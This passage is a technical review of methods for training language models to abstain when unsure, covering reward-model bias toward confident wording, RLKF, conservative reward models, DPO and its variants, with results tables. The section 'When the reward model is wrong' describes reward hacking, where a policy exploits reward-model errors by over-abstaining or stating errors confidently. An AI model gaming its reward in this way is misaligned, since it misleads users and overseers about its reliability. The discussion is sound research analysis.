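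In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models favour confident wording. They attached random confidence scores to existing responses and compared how reward models rated the same response with high and low scores. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence versions, even for responses that people had rejected. On a multiple-choice test, models also stated high confidence far more uniformly after PPO or DPO than before.

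Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark. It added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers and left others direct. A sound reward model should prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer. The benchmark leader did so for 2.4% of wrong answers on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and 0.7% on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. Averaged over the five models, correct answers beat wrong ones 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer was hedged. The one exception to the pattern was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which favoured the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on one of the four datasets.

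Both groups found partial remedies. Leng and colleagues continued training the reward model on pairs that rank high stated confidence above low when the response was the chosen one, and low above high when it was the rejected one. For a Llama 3 8B model on GSM8K, PPO with the corrected reward model reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. But calibration error can fall simply because a model states lower confidence everywhere, and abstention depends on how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, with direct answers, calibration error fell from 17.3% to 12.1%, but a measure of that separation also fell, from 0.58 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

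Fein and colleagues found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that distinguishes hedged from direct answers, and removed it without changing the weights. Before the change, the benchmark leader scored the direct version of a correct MMLU answer above the hedged version more than 98% of the time, whether or not it could pick out the correct answer itself. Afterwards, it scored the direct version higher 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% of the time on those it got wrong. So the reward model had some information about its own reliability, which its bias toward direct wording had hidden. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%.

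These results bear on abstention only indirectly, because a hedged answer is still an answer. Reward models also do not always favour definite answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models favoured vague and jargon-heavy responses more than people did. Reward models may penalise vagueness less than hedging because a vague response can avoid error without admitting ignorance.

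A reward model can also fit the pairs by learning about length, because an abstention is usually one sentence while a wrong answer may run to a page. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) rewrote abstentions and bad answers in their training pairs to match the length of good answers. An 8-billion-parameter model ranked 61.9% of test pairs correctly when trained on the original legal pairs and 81.8% when trained with the rewritten pairs. They scored responses by the probability the model gave to the text, a method especially sensitive to length. A reward model with its own scoring layer may be less affected, but the problem is still worth checking for when using a short abstention template.

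### The experiment by Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). They build preference pairs from the model's own responses, train the reward model on generic pairs and then on the pairs they built, and run PPO.

Of the 14,000 generated arithmetic questions, 10,000 were used for the reward model, 3,000 for PPO and 1,000 for testing. GSM8K provided another 2,000 problems for the reward model and 1,000 for PPO. A separate experiment used 20,000 TriviaQA questions for training and 11,313 for testing. PPO made only one pass through its questions.

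They compared the result with several alternatives. They ran Llama 2-Chat both without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and with its default one, which tells it not to share false information when it doesn't know the answer. In-context learning put ten worked examples in the prompt, five of them abstentions. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used the reward model trained only on generic pairs. Rule-based PPO replaced the reward model with fixed scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The SFT model learned to reproduce the chosen responses to the 10,000 arithmetic questions.

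The table shows the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, followed by the reliability score. The abstention and wrong-answer percentages follow from the paper's reported accuracy and truthfulness.

| Method | Arithmetic | Reliability | GSM8K | Reliability | TriviaQA | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 36.1 / 4.5 / 59.4 | 40.4 | 24.6 / 1.6 / 73.8 | 26.2 | 58.9 / 2.3 / 38.8 | 61.1 |
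| Default system prompt | 24.1 / 44.9 / 31.0 | 48.8 | 10.4 / 53.9 / 35.7 | 35.2 | 42.4 / 21.3 / 36.3 | 59.2 |
| In-context learning | 37.3 / 8.1 / 54.6 | 44.7 | 8.0 / 57.5 / 34.5 | 32.4 | – | – |
| Ordinary RLHF | 27.4 / 31.7 / 40.9 | 49.1 | 17.4 / 25.5 / 57.1 | 36.4 | 51.7 / 11.6 / 36.7 | 62.0 |
| Rule-based PPO | 27.6 / 40.0 / 32.4 | 51.6 | 8.6 / 51.0 / 40.4 | 33.6 | – | – |
| SFT | 52.4 / 9.8 / 37.8 | 61.2 | 4.7 / 79.8 / 15.5 | 20.8 | – | – |
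| RLKF | 31.9 / 56.2 / 11.9 | 56.5 | 17.0 / 42.6 / 40.4 | 41.5 | 50.1 / 31.8 / 18.1 | 71.8 |

RLKF cut arithmetic errors to 11.9%, from 59.4% for the model without a system prompt, while lowering accuracy by about 4 points. The default system prompt also produced many abstentions, but they were poorly targeted, since accuracy fell by 12 points and 31% of the answers were still wrong.

On arithmetic, SFT beat RLKF by 61.2 to 56.5 on reliability, the researchers' own measure. This is partly because SFT improved the model's arithmetic, since many of the chosen responses it learned from were correct solutions. The way reliability is calculated also contributed. It combines truthfulness and accuracy using a weight α, which Xu and colleagues set for these results to the share of questions the model answers, so models that answer at different rates are scored with different weightings. With the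 same α for both, RLKF comes out ahead whenever α exceeds about 0.44. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which corresponds to α = 0.5, gives RLKF 20.0 points and SFT 14.6. RLKF is therefore the better choice for users who mind errors at least as much as missing answers, while SFT suits those who mind errors only mildly.

On GSM8K, the SFT model abstained on 80% of the problems and got fewer than 5% right, so what it had learned from arithmetic carried over badly. Xu and colleagues call this overfitting. RLKF has the best reliability on GSM8K, though the comparison isn't quite even because RLKF had seen GSM8K problems in training and SFT had not. Only 29.6% of RLKF's attempted answers were correct. Its correct-minus-wrong score is −23.4, close to the −25.3 of the default system prompt and well below the zero a model would get by abstaining on everything.

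TriviaQA is the best test of factual knowledge of the three. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 50.1%, while errors fell from 38.8% to 18.1%. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.43 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Ordinary RLHF lowered accuracy almost as much, to 51.7%, but removed hardly any errors, so some of the accuracy loss may come from PPO training in general rather than from learning to abstain.

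Rule-based PPO did worse than RLKF on arithmetic, even though its rewards were always accurate. This might be because RLKF's reward model had learned from 10,000 labelled arithmetic questions before PPO began, while the policy could learn from the fixed rule only during one pass over the PPO questions. That difference also makes this a weak test of fixed rewards, and later groups have trained models with them much more thoroughly.

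A system that sampled several answers and abstained when they disagreed did better than RLKF on both mathematical tests, without any training. Its reliability was 62.3 on arithmetic and 44.6 on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues estimate that it takes ten times as much compute to run as RLKF, because it needs five samples and a further model call to extract the answer from each.

### Where the abstentions went

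Before RLKF, under the default system prompt, Llama 2-Chat abstained at similar rates on all kinds of arithmetic. RLKF lowered the rate on easier questions, such as addition, and raised it on multiplication and division. Afterwards, the model abstained on 4% of additions, 57% of subtractions, 73% of divisions and 90% of multiplications. When it answered, it was right between 66% and 83% of the time on each operation, which suggests that it applied a roughly consistent standard for when to answer.

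This is the desired behaviour, but arithmetic questions show the operation and the number of digits, so a model could learn to abstain from multiplying long numbers without using any signal about its own chance of success. Trivia questions offer fewer such clues, so the rise in precision on TriviaQA from 60.2% to 73.5% is better evidence that the policy learned something about its knowledge.

Xu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on the arithmetic questions. It got 81.5% right and abstained on fewer than 1%. They write that it was less reliable than their RLKF model on the harder questions, but by their own score GPT-4o did better on multiplication, with 49.8 to the RLKF model's 47.8. The claim does hold if reliability means giving few wrong answers, since GPT-4o got half the multiplications wrong and the RLKF model fewer than 2%.

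### When the reward model is wrong

PPO raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Researchers call the result reward hacking. If the reward model overrates "I don't know", the policy can learn to give that answer to every question, and if it overrates confident wording, the policy can learn to state errors confidently.

Errors in the reward model are most dangerous where its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, because a small error can then flip the policy's behaviour on a whole topic. If every answer about composers' graves scores 0.5 and abstaining scores 0.3, the policy does best by always answering. If the answers score 0.1 instead, it does best by never answering. The penalty for diverging from the reference model makes this change less abrupt, and it also keeps the policy from drifting towards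 unusual responses that the reward model wasn't trained on.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a fixed reward of 1 for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could get the maximum reward by abstaining on every question. Yet after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Among the PopQA questions it attempted, it got 40.2% right, compared with 22.3% before training. For GPQA, the same measure of precision was 60.9% after training and 49.4% before. According to the paper, keeping confident correct answers and replacing doubtful ones gets the reward with the least change to the model. On a question that the model always gets right, abstaining adds no reward, and any move toward it incurs a penalty for changing the model.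 A weaker penalty or longer training could still lead the model to abstain more often.

Other developers add a correction for hedging to the reward itself. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, counts hedging words such as "possibly" and "seems" and allows a certain number based on the description's length. Each extra hedging word multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), a cut of about 10%, so five extra words cut it by 39%. This discourages the policy from hedging everywhere to get a higher score from the judge. It would also penalize a description with many honest doubts, because a word count doesn't show whether a doubt is justified.

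Kang and colleagues designed conservative reward models to avoid overrating responses. They argue that scores that are too high do more damage than scores that are too low, because PPO reinforces overrated falsehoods, whereas underrating makes the policy say less. To train a conservative reward model, they sample responses from the pretrained model it starts from, label them for truth, and train on the labeled responses. Most of what the pretrained model writes about unfamiliar topics is false, so the unfamiliar examples in the training data mostly have low scores, and the reward model learns to score unfamiliar material low.

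Unlike those of Xu and colleagues, their reward models weren't trained on preference pairs and never compared an abstention with an answer. The task was to write short biographies and plot summaries, and each response gained 2 points for every true fact and lost 3 for every false one. The model could abstain on a single detail by leaving it out, which scored zero, so including a detail raised the expected score only when it had more than a 60% chance of being true.

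Two reward models were trained on 10,000 labelled examples each, one with samples from Llama 2 7B, the model that PPO would later train, and the other with samples from GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model. The second reward model badly overrated responses on unfamiliar subjects. The share of true facts in the final responses was as follows:

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
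| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5 samples | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two PPO models produced about the same number of true facts, so the conservative model did better by leaving out false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model invented a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The conservative model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. That answer still contains a mistake, since the show was a television series, but it has far fewer invented details.

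The result supports building abstention pairs from the policy's own responses, because it shows the harm when the reward model learns from a model that knows more. It is less useful for questions that the policy partly knows. Kang and colleagues say that their account covers wholly unfamiliar material and leaves open what happens with partly familiar material. The year of Clara Schumann's death is partly familiar to the example model, which got it right six times in ten. A reward model that penalizes every doubtful answer would push the policy to withhold it.

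## How does DPO learn abstention from a fixed set of pairs?

DPO can pursue PPO's objective without a separate reward model because the language model's own probabilities can play that role.

### From PPO's objective to a loss on pairs

For any reward r, the policy that maximizes PPO's objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided the sum by solving the equation for the reward:

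r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The reward model's loss uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards, so Z(x), which is the same for both, cancels. Substituting the difference into that loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × shift), where

shift = log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)).

Suppose the chosen response y₊ is the abstention template and the rejected response y₋ is "Frankfurt", the wrong city for Clara Schumann's grave. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the template has become since training began, and the second measures the same for "Frankfurt". The shift is the first minus the second, measured in nats. Each nat multiplies the odds of the template over "Frankfurt" by about 2.7. With a larger β, a smaller shift is enough to lower the loss, so the model stays closer to the reference model.

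Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the shift is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a strength proportional to β × σ(−β × shift). The second factor, the weight, starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the shift grows, so training concentrates on the pairs with the lowest shift. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

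### How a slight majority becomes near-certain behaviour

For a single pair, the loss keeps falling as the shift grows, so there is no finite optimum. A limit appears only when pairs conflict. Suppose a model can't distinguish the composers whose graves it can place from those whose graves it can't. A share q of the pairs on these questions ranks answering above abstaining, the rest rank abstaining above answering, and any change in the model's behaviour affects all the questions alike. The average loss is then lowest when σ(β × shift toward answering) equals q, which gives

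odds of answering over abstaining = reference odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β).

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves the same formula for two responses that many people have compared, where q is the share who prefer the first.

Cheng and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. If 60% of the pairs favour answering, the formula multiplies the odds of answering by 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58. The optimal model would then answer 98% of these questions if the reference model answered half of them, and 87% if the reference model answered 10%. The table shows how often the optimal model answers if the reference model answers half the time.

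| Share of pairs favouring answering | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Whether this amplification is a fault depends on the penalty for errors. If the model can place 60% of the graves correctly but can't tell which ones, answering every question gives the best correct-minus-wrong score. If each error loses 3 points, the model should abstain on all of them, but the optimum is still to answer nearly all because the formula doesn't include a penalty for errors.

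A developer could build in a penalty for errors by repeating the abstention pairs. If each one is counted three times, there are 60 pairs that favor answering and 120 that favor abstaining, so q falls to 1/3 and the factor becomes 1/1,024. In general, counting each abstention pair L times moves the tipping point to L/(1 + L), the same threshold as an error penalty of L points would give.

Researchers can also change q by accident when they collect pairs. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions about graves. If it already abstains every time on 10 of the 40 it doesn't know, those 10 produce no pairs because there is no wrong answer to reject. Answering is then preferred in 60 out of 90 pairs instead of 60 out of 100, and the factor rises from 58 to 1,024, even though the model's knowledge is the same.

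The formula assumes that the model treats all the questions alike, that the pairs represent them fairly, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, a model usually has some signal of which questions it can answer correctly, and the text of an answer differs from question to question. The formula therefore indicates how strongly the pairs push the model toward abstaining or answering, but it does not predict the abstention rate.

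Training also stops well short of the optimum. When 60% of the pairs push one way and 40% push the other, the net push starts at a fifth of what it would be if all the pairs agreed, and it falls to zero as the shift approaches its target. When all the pairs agree, the target is infinitely far away. Cheng and colleagues made a single pass through their pairs with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 1/200 of the rate they used for SFT.

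Chen and colleagues measured the shortfall in models trained on general preference data. Zephyr and Tulu 2, two 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 42% of test pairs. Perfect optimization would have given a median of about 99% over a range of β. Longer responses have lower probabilities, which disadvantages many preferred responses, but adjusting for length raised the models' figures only to 53% or 54%.

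### When the reference model favours the wrong answer

DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so it can treat a pair as nearly learned while the model still gives the wrong answer. Suppose the reference model gives "Frankfurt" a log-probability 10 nats higher than the abstention template, which makes "Frankfurt" about 22,000 times as probable. The table shows this pair during training with β = 0.1, alongside a pair whose responses start out equally probable. The odds are for the template against the wrong answer.

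| Shift | Loss | Weight | Odds, starting 10 nats behind | Odds, starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 to 22,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 nats | 0.47 | 0.38 | 1 to 150 | 150 to 1 |
| 10 nats | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 15 nats | 0.20 | 0.18 | 150 to 1 | 3.3 million to 1 |

By the time the template and "Frankfurt" are equally likely, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31 and the pair's gradient weight has nearly halved. At the same loss, in the pair whose responses started equally likely, the template is 22,000 times as likely as the wrong answer. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the model abstains. If the reference model favored the wrong answer by 50 nats, the loss would have to fall below 0.01 before the two responses were equally likely. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking of two responses.

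It makes sense to fine-tune on abstentions first, because this leaves DPO a much smaller gap to close between the probabilities of abstaining and answering. Before SFT, a chat model is very unlikely to produce the exact 18-word sentence that Cheng and colleagues use, because the sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. After SFT, the later words are nearly certain once the first few have appeared, so the gap depends mostly on whether the model begins its response with that sentence or with an answer.

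Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the fading push "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. They examined about 61,000 pairs of general preference data with three versions of Llama 3 8B as the reference model. Even the strongest version, which had already been through preference training, gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45% of pairs. A better reference model reduces the problem, but much of it remains.

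The proposed remedy, HyPO, changes one term in the DPO loss. If the reference model favours the rejected response, HyPO treats the reference model as neutral. Otherwise, it works like DPO. In the "Frankfurt" example, the loss would start at 1.31 and still be 0.69 when the model being trained assigned the two responses equal probability. The gradient weight would then be 0.5, compared with 0.27 under DPO.

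Under identical settings, the chosen response was more probable than the rejected one in 55.9% of held-out pairs after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. An automated judge preferred the HyPO model's responses 55.9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 41.2% over DPO for a fuller version of HyPO, which also uses a stronger reference model and an added margin.

They didn't test abstention, where the same change would carry two risks. First, it makes labelling errors more harmful, a limitation that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. If an answer key accepted only "Robert Schumann" and the model wrote "the composer Schumann", a string search would mark the answer wrong, and HyPO would train the model strongly against a correct response that the reference model favoured. Second, a confident error may look the same inside the model as a confident correct answer, so training harder toward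 abstention on the errors could also make the model abstain on questions it can answer. The change may still be worthwhile, because confident errors are the most likely to mislead people, but finding out would require an experiment that counts the correct answers lost.

### Cheng and colleagues' recipe

Cheng and colleagues used half of their 78,899 training questions for ten epochs of SFT and the other half to build the preference pairs. They split the data because a model that had already trained on a question ten times with the right response would make few of the mistakes needed to build the pairs. The fine-tuned model was both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. They held back 10% of the pairs to choose the best checkpoint. DPO ran on 8 GPUs, while their PPO run used 32.

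They also added a small SFT term to the loss:

total loss = DPO loss + α × SFT loss on the chosen response.

The SFT loss is the average of −log p over the response's tokens, the words and word pieces a model produces one at a time. The table gives the truthful rate for different values of α.

| Knowledge threshold | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.28% | 72.39% | 72.06% | 72.31% | 72.08% |
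| 1.0 | 66.14% | 77.89% | 76.68% | 75.55% | 75.72% |

At a threshold of 1.0, the smallest weight raised the truthful rate by almost 12 points, and larger weights did slightly worse. At 0.5, every weight lowered the rate by about 2 points. Cheng and colleagues report trouble with reproducing the template only at 1.0.

The SFT term has a weight of only 0.01 and the template is about 20 tokens long, so at the start of training the term pushes the template's probability up about a hundredth as strongly as the DPO loss does. If such a weak term can add 12 points, the problem it fixed was probably small. It may have been little more than reworded abstentions that their search for the template missed. Rerunning the evaluation with a more flexible detector would show how much of the gain was real, but they report no such check for this comparison.

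### How DPO can lose the template

The DPO loss depends on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall even if the chosen response becomes less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training lowers these to 0.2 and 0.001, the ratio of chosen to rejected rises from 4 to 200, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. But the chosen response is now half as likely, and the total probability of responses outside the pair has risen from 0.5 to about 0.8.

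The rejected response's log-probability also has more room to fall than the chosen response's has to rise. Raising the chosen response's probability from 0.4 to 1 adds only 0.9 nats to the shift, whereas the rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit, so any large shift must come mostly from the rejected response. *Rethinking DPO* reports that the rejected response's term can dominate training, and that adding a likelihood term for the chosen response, much like the SFT term above, avoids the problem.

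When training lowers the probability of the preferred response, it matters which other responses become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the responses that gained probability included "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer.

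In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs intended to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The experiment measured safety refusals rather than admissions of ignorance, but it shows that DPO can make a model less likely to decline even when the pairs favour declining.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to similarity between the two responses, measured from the model's internal representations. The more alike the responses are, the more the chosen one's probability tends to fall along with the rejected one's. By this account, a pair that ranks "1896" above "1887" for the year Clara Schumann died is riskier than one that ranks an abstention above "Frankfurt". The three-case rule of Xu and colleagues produces many pairs of the first kind. Training against "1887" could also lower the probability of "1896" and leave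 a third year as the most likely answer.

Similarity alone doesn't explain why Cheng and colleagues' model lost its template, since the template looks nothing like an answer to a trivia question. Another possible cause is that the template is the chosen response for unknown questions and the rejected one for known questions. The two kinds of pair push the probabilities of its later words in opposite directions, so the DPO loss does little to preserve the exact wording, and a weak but steady SFT term could determine whether it survives. This can only be part of the explanation, because the wording survived at a threshold of 0.5, where more questions count as known and the template is therefore rejected more often.

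The SFT term helps less in other settings. Yuan and colleagues tried five weights for it on general preference data. The best weight raised the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response was the more probable one from 55.9% to only 56.3%. Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs with very similar responses prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term. Some methods for training models that consult documents add further losses.

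### Better answers or more abstentions?

DPO on generic preference data can increase hallucination, because people often prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain correct one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, adapt DPO to correct this. Their method, F-DPO, uses a label for each response, factual or hallucinated. If the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then subtracts a margin λ from the shift in every pair that has a factual chosen response and a hallucinated rejected one:

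loss = −log σ(β × (shift − λ)).

The main experiments use λ = 100. If β is 0.1, the loss on such a pair starts at 10 instead of 0.69, and the weight stays near 1 until the shift is close to 100 nats. The margin therefore keeps the weight near its maximum for much longer, including on pairs where the reference model favours the wrong response.

The fixed set contained 45,000 pairs built from a public preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini labeled the responses, and a language model wrote extra wrong answers by inserting two or three errors into correct ones. The seven trained models had 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored their responses for factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination.

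| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO gave a lower rate than standard DPO in all seven, and a lower rate than the untrained model in all but Gemma-2-2B, where the rate rose slightly. Chaduvula and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent across all the models.

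These results are evidence that the models give better answers, but not that they learned to abstain. The researchers describe no abstention pairs and report no abstention rates. They prompted the judge to label vague or incomplete responses as hallucinated, so "I don't know" would probably get the same label as a wrong answer. If so, a pair comparing the two would get no margin, and its order would depend on the original preference data. The labels also don't depend on each model's knowledge. All seven models trained on the same data, so the smallest probably learned to prefer some answers outside its knowledge.

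Their test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, has the same limitation. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5% on a multiple-choice version, where the model picks the one true answer and can't abstain. On the open-ended questions, some of the fall in hallucination might come from more cautious responses, since an abstention contains no false claims for a judge to penalize, but the published figures don't show how much came from caution and how much from knowledge.

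Adding a margin to every pair that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer can reflect the penalty for an error only to a limited extent. Suppose again that the model can't tell the questions apart, and that the reference model is neutral. Even with an enormous margin, the optimal model would still favour answering once more than two thirds of the pairs did, which corresponds to an error penalty of 2 points. Repeating abstention pairs can reflect larger penalties, with no upper limit.

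### What a fixed dataset misses

Rafailov and colleagues assume that the responses in the pairs come from the reference model. That holds at the start of Cheng and colleagues' DPO run, but the pairs stay fixed as the model changes during training. If the pair for Clara Schumann's grave ranks the template above "Frankfurt", training lowers the probability of "Frankfurt", and some of that probability may move to "Leipzig" or "Vienna". Unlike PPO, DPO cannot penalize those new answers.

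*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a counterexample in which DPO can lower its loss while moving most of the probability to a response much worse than any in the pairs. The reference model produces only two responses, one slightly better than the other. The pairs come from this model, so they never include the third, much worse response. Suppose the model starts at 60% for the template and 40% for "Frankfurt", and ends at 9% for the template, 1% for "Frankfurt" and 90% for "Vienna". With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

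In PPO's objective, the penalty for moving away from the reference model would be large enough to prevent such a change. DPO is derived from that objective, but its loss compares the trained model with the reference model only on responses in the dataset. The two methods share an optimum only under ideal conditions, which include having pairs that cover every response the trained model might give.

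Chen and colleagues found that early in training, while a model was still close to the reference model, ranking the fixed pairs more accurately correlated with producing better responses. Once the model had moved too far away, the relationship reversed. For abstention training, this is a reason to choose the stopping point by sampling new responses and counting correct answers, abstentions and errors, rather than by the loss on held-out pairs.

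Pairs from another source have the opposite problem, because they may contain responses that the model would never give. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue this in *P²-DPO* for models that answer questions about images. They point out that if the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy must too. They also claim that the push on such responses vanishes during training. That can't be true at the start, when the model and the reference model are identical and DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5.

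DPO might succeed in teaching the model a response it never gives on its own, which is a danger for abstention. The example model never answers "Bonn" when asked where Clara Schumann is buried. If a developer took "Bonn" from the answer key and made it the chosen response, training would reward the model for stating a fact it lacked, and it might learn to guess about other graves too. Zhang and colleagues build both responses from the model's own outputs and keep a pair only if the gap in the reference model's probabilities falls within a set range. Such a filter would remove pairs with a 10-nat gap, but in abstention data those pairs include the most confident errors.

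### Repeating DPO in rounds

Iterative DPO uses a series of datasets instead of a single fixed one. A developer trains on one set of pairs, samples new responses from the trained model, makes new pairs from those responses, and trains again. The trained model usually becomes the reference model for the next round.

Suppose after one round the model answers the question about the grave with the template 50% of the time, "Leipzig" 30%, "Vienna" 15% and "Frankfurt" 5%. The second round can include pairs that rank the template above "Leipzig" and above "Vienna", which the first round didn't cover. Questions the model now handles correctly every time need no more pairs, so training can focus on the remaining mistakes.

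A new reference model also restores the weight on pairs whose preferred answer started far behind. If the first round brought the template level with "Frankfurt" from 10 nats behind, the second starts with a shift of 0 and the weight back at 0.5. Yuan and colleagues test TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training but keeps the same pairs. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, it won 31.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a test of general helpfulness, after adjustment for length, against 24.3% for standard DPO. So updating the reference model can help even without new pairs, although this test didn't measure abstention.

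The drawback is that nothing then keeps the model close to its starting point. When 60% of the pairs favour answering and β is 0.1, the optimum of one round multiplies the odds of answering by 58. A second round with the same mix and a new reference model would bring the total to about 3,300. Two such rounds have the same optimum as one round with half the β. A developer can prevent this by keeping the original reference model, but then the weight doesn't recover between rounds.

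Relabelling questions between rounds is another risk, because it can increase over-abstention. If the trained model abstains in all ten samples, a rule that counts correct responses would label the question unknown even if the model could answer it. The next round would then reinforce the abstention, and the problem would grow with each round. It is safer to keep the labels from before the model learned to abstain, or to require an answer when testing which questions it can answer. Cheng and colleagues already do the first in their single round, taking labels from the original chat model and wrong answers from the fine-tuned one.

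## How well do the trained models separate known from unknown questions?

A model that abstains more often will make fewer errors even if it chooses at random which questions to decline. Training has taught it something about its own knowledge only if it abstains mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested this most fully for Llama 2, because they applied six methods to the same model and scored them against the same labels.

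### Six methods on one model

The model was Llama-2-7b-chat, and the main test set had 11,313 TriviaQA questions. The baseline was the same model without further training, prompted to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Best-of-ten samples ten responses from a fine-tuned model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Relabelled SFT puts a confidence level in front of each question.

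Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of questions not used in training. The first was 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real queries that people typed into Google. The second was 8,857 questions from ALCUNA about entities invented by altering the attributes of real ones, so no model can have learned the answers.

The table gives percentages of all questions in each test. "Abstained" counts only abstentions on questions labelled unknown at a threshold of 1.0, and the truthful rate is the sum of the two columns before it. The first row shows what a model would score if it followed the labels perfectly.

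| Method | TriviaQA: correct | Abstained | Truthful rate | Natural Questions: correct | Abstained | Truthful rate | ALCUNA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the labels | 45.1 | 55.0 | 100 | 24.7 | 75.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompting | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 41.7 | 61.5 | 91.7 |
| SFT | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 15.9 | 54.0 | 69.9 | 98.0 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 20.9 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 98.1 |
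| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 23.1 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 92.7 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 20.6 | 47.4 | 68.0 | 98.3 |
| Relabelled SFT | 27.4 | 48.6 | 75.9 | 15.4 | 56.9 | 72.3 | 99.0 |

On TriviaQA, SFT raised the truthful rate by almost 8 points over prompting but lowered the share of correct answers by almost 9 points. DPO raised the truthful rate by 11 points and gave slightly more correct answers than prompting did. Cheng and colleagues conclude that SFT makes the model too conservative and that preference training corrects this.

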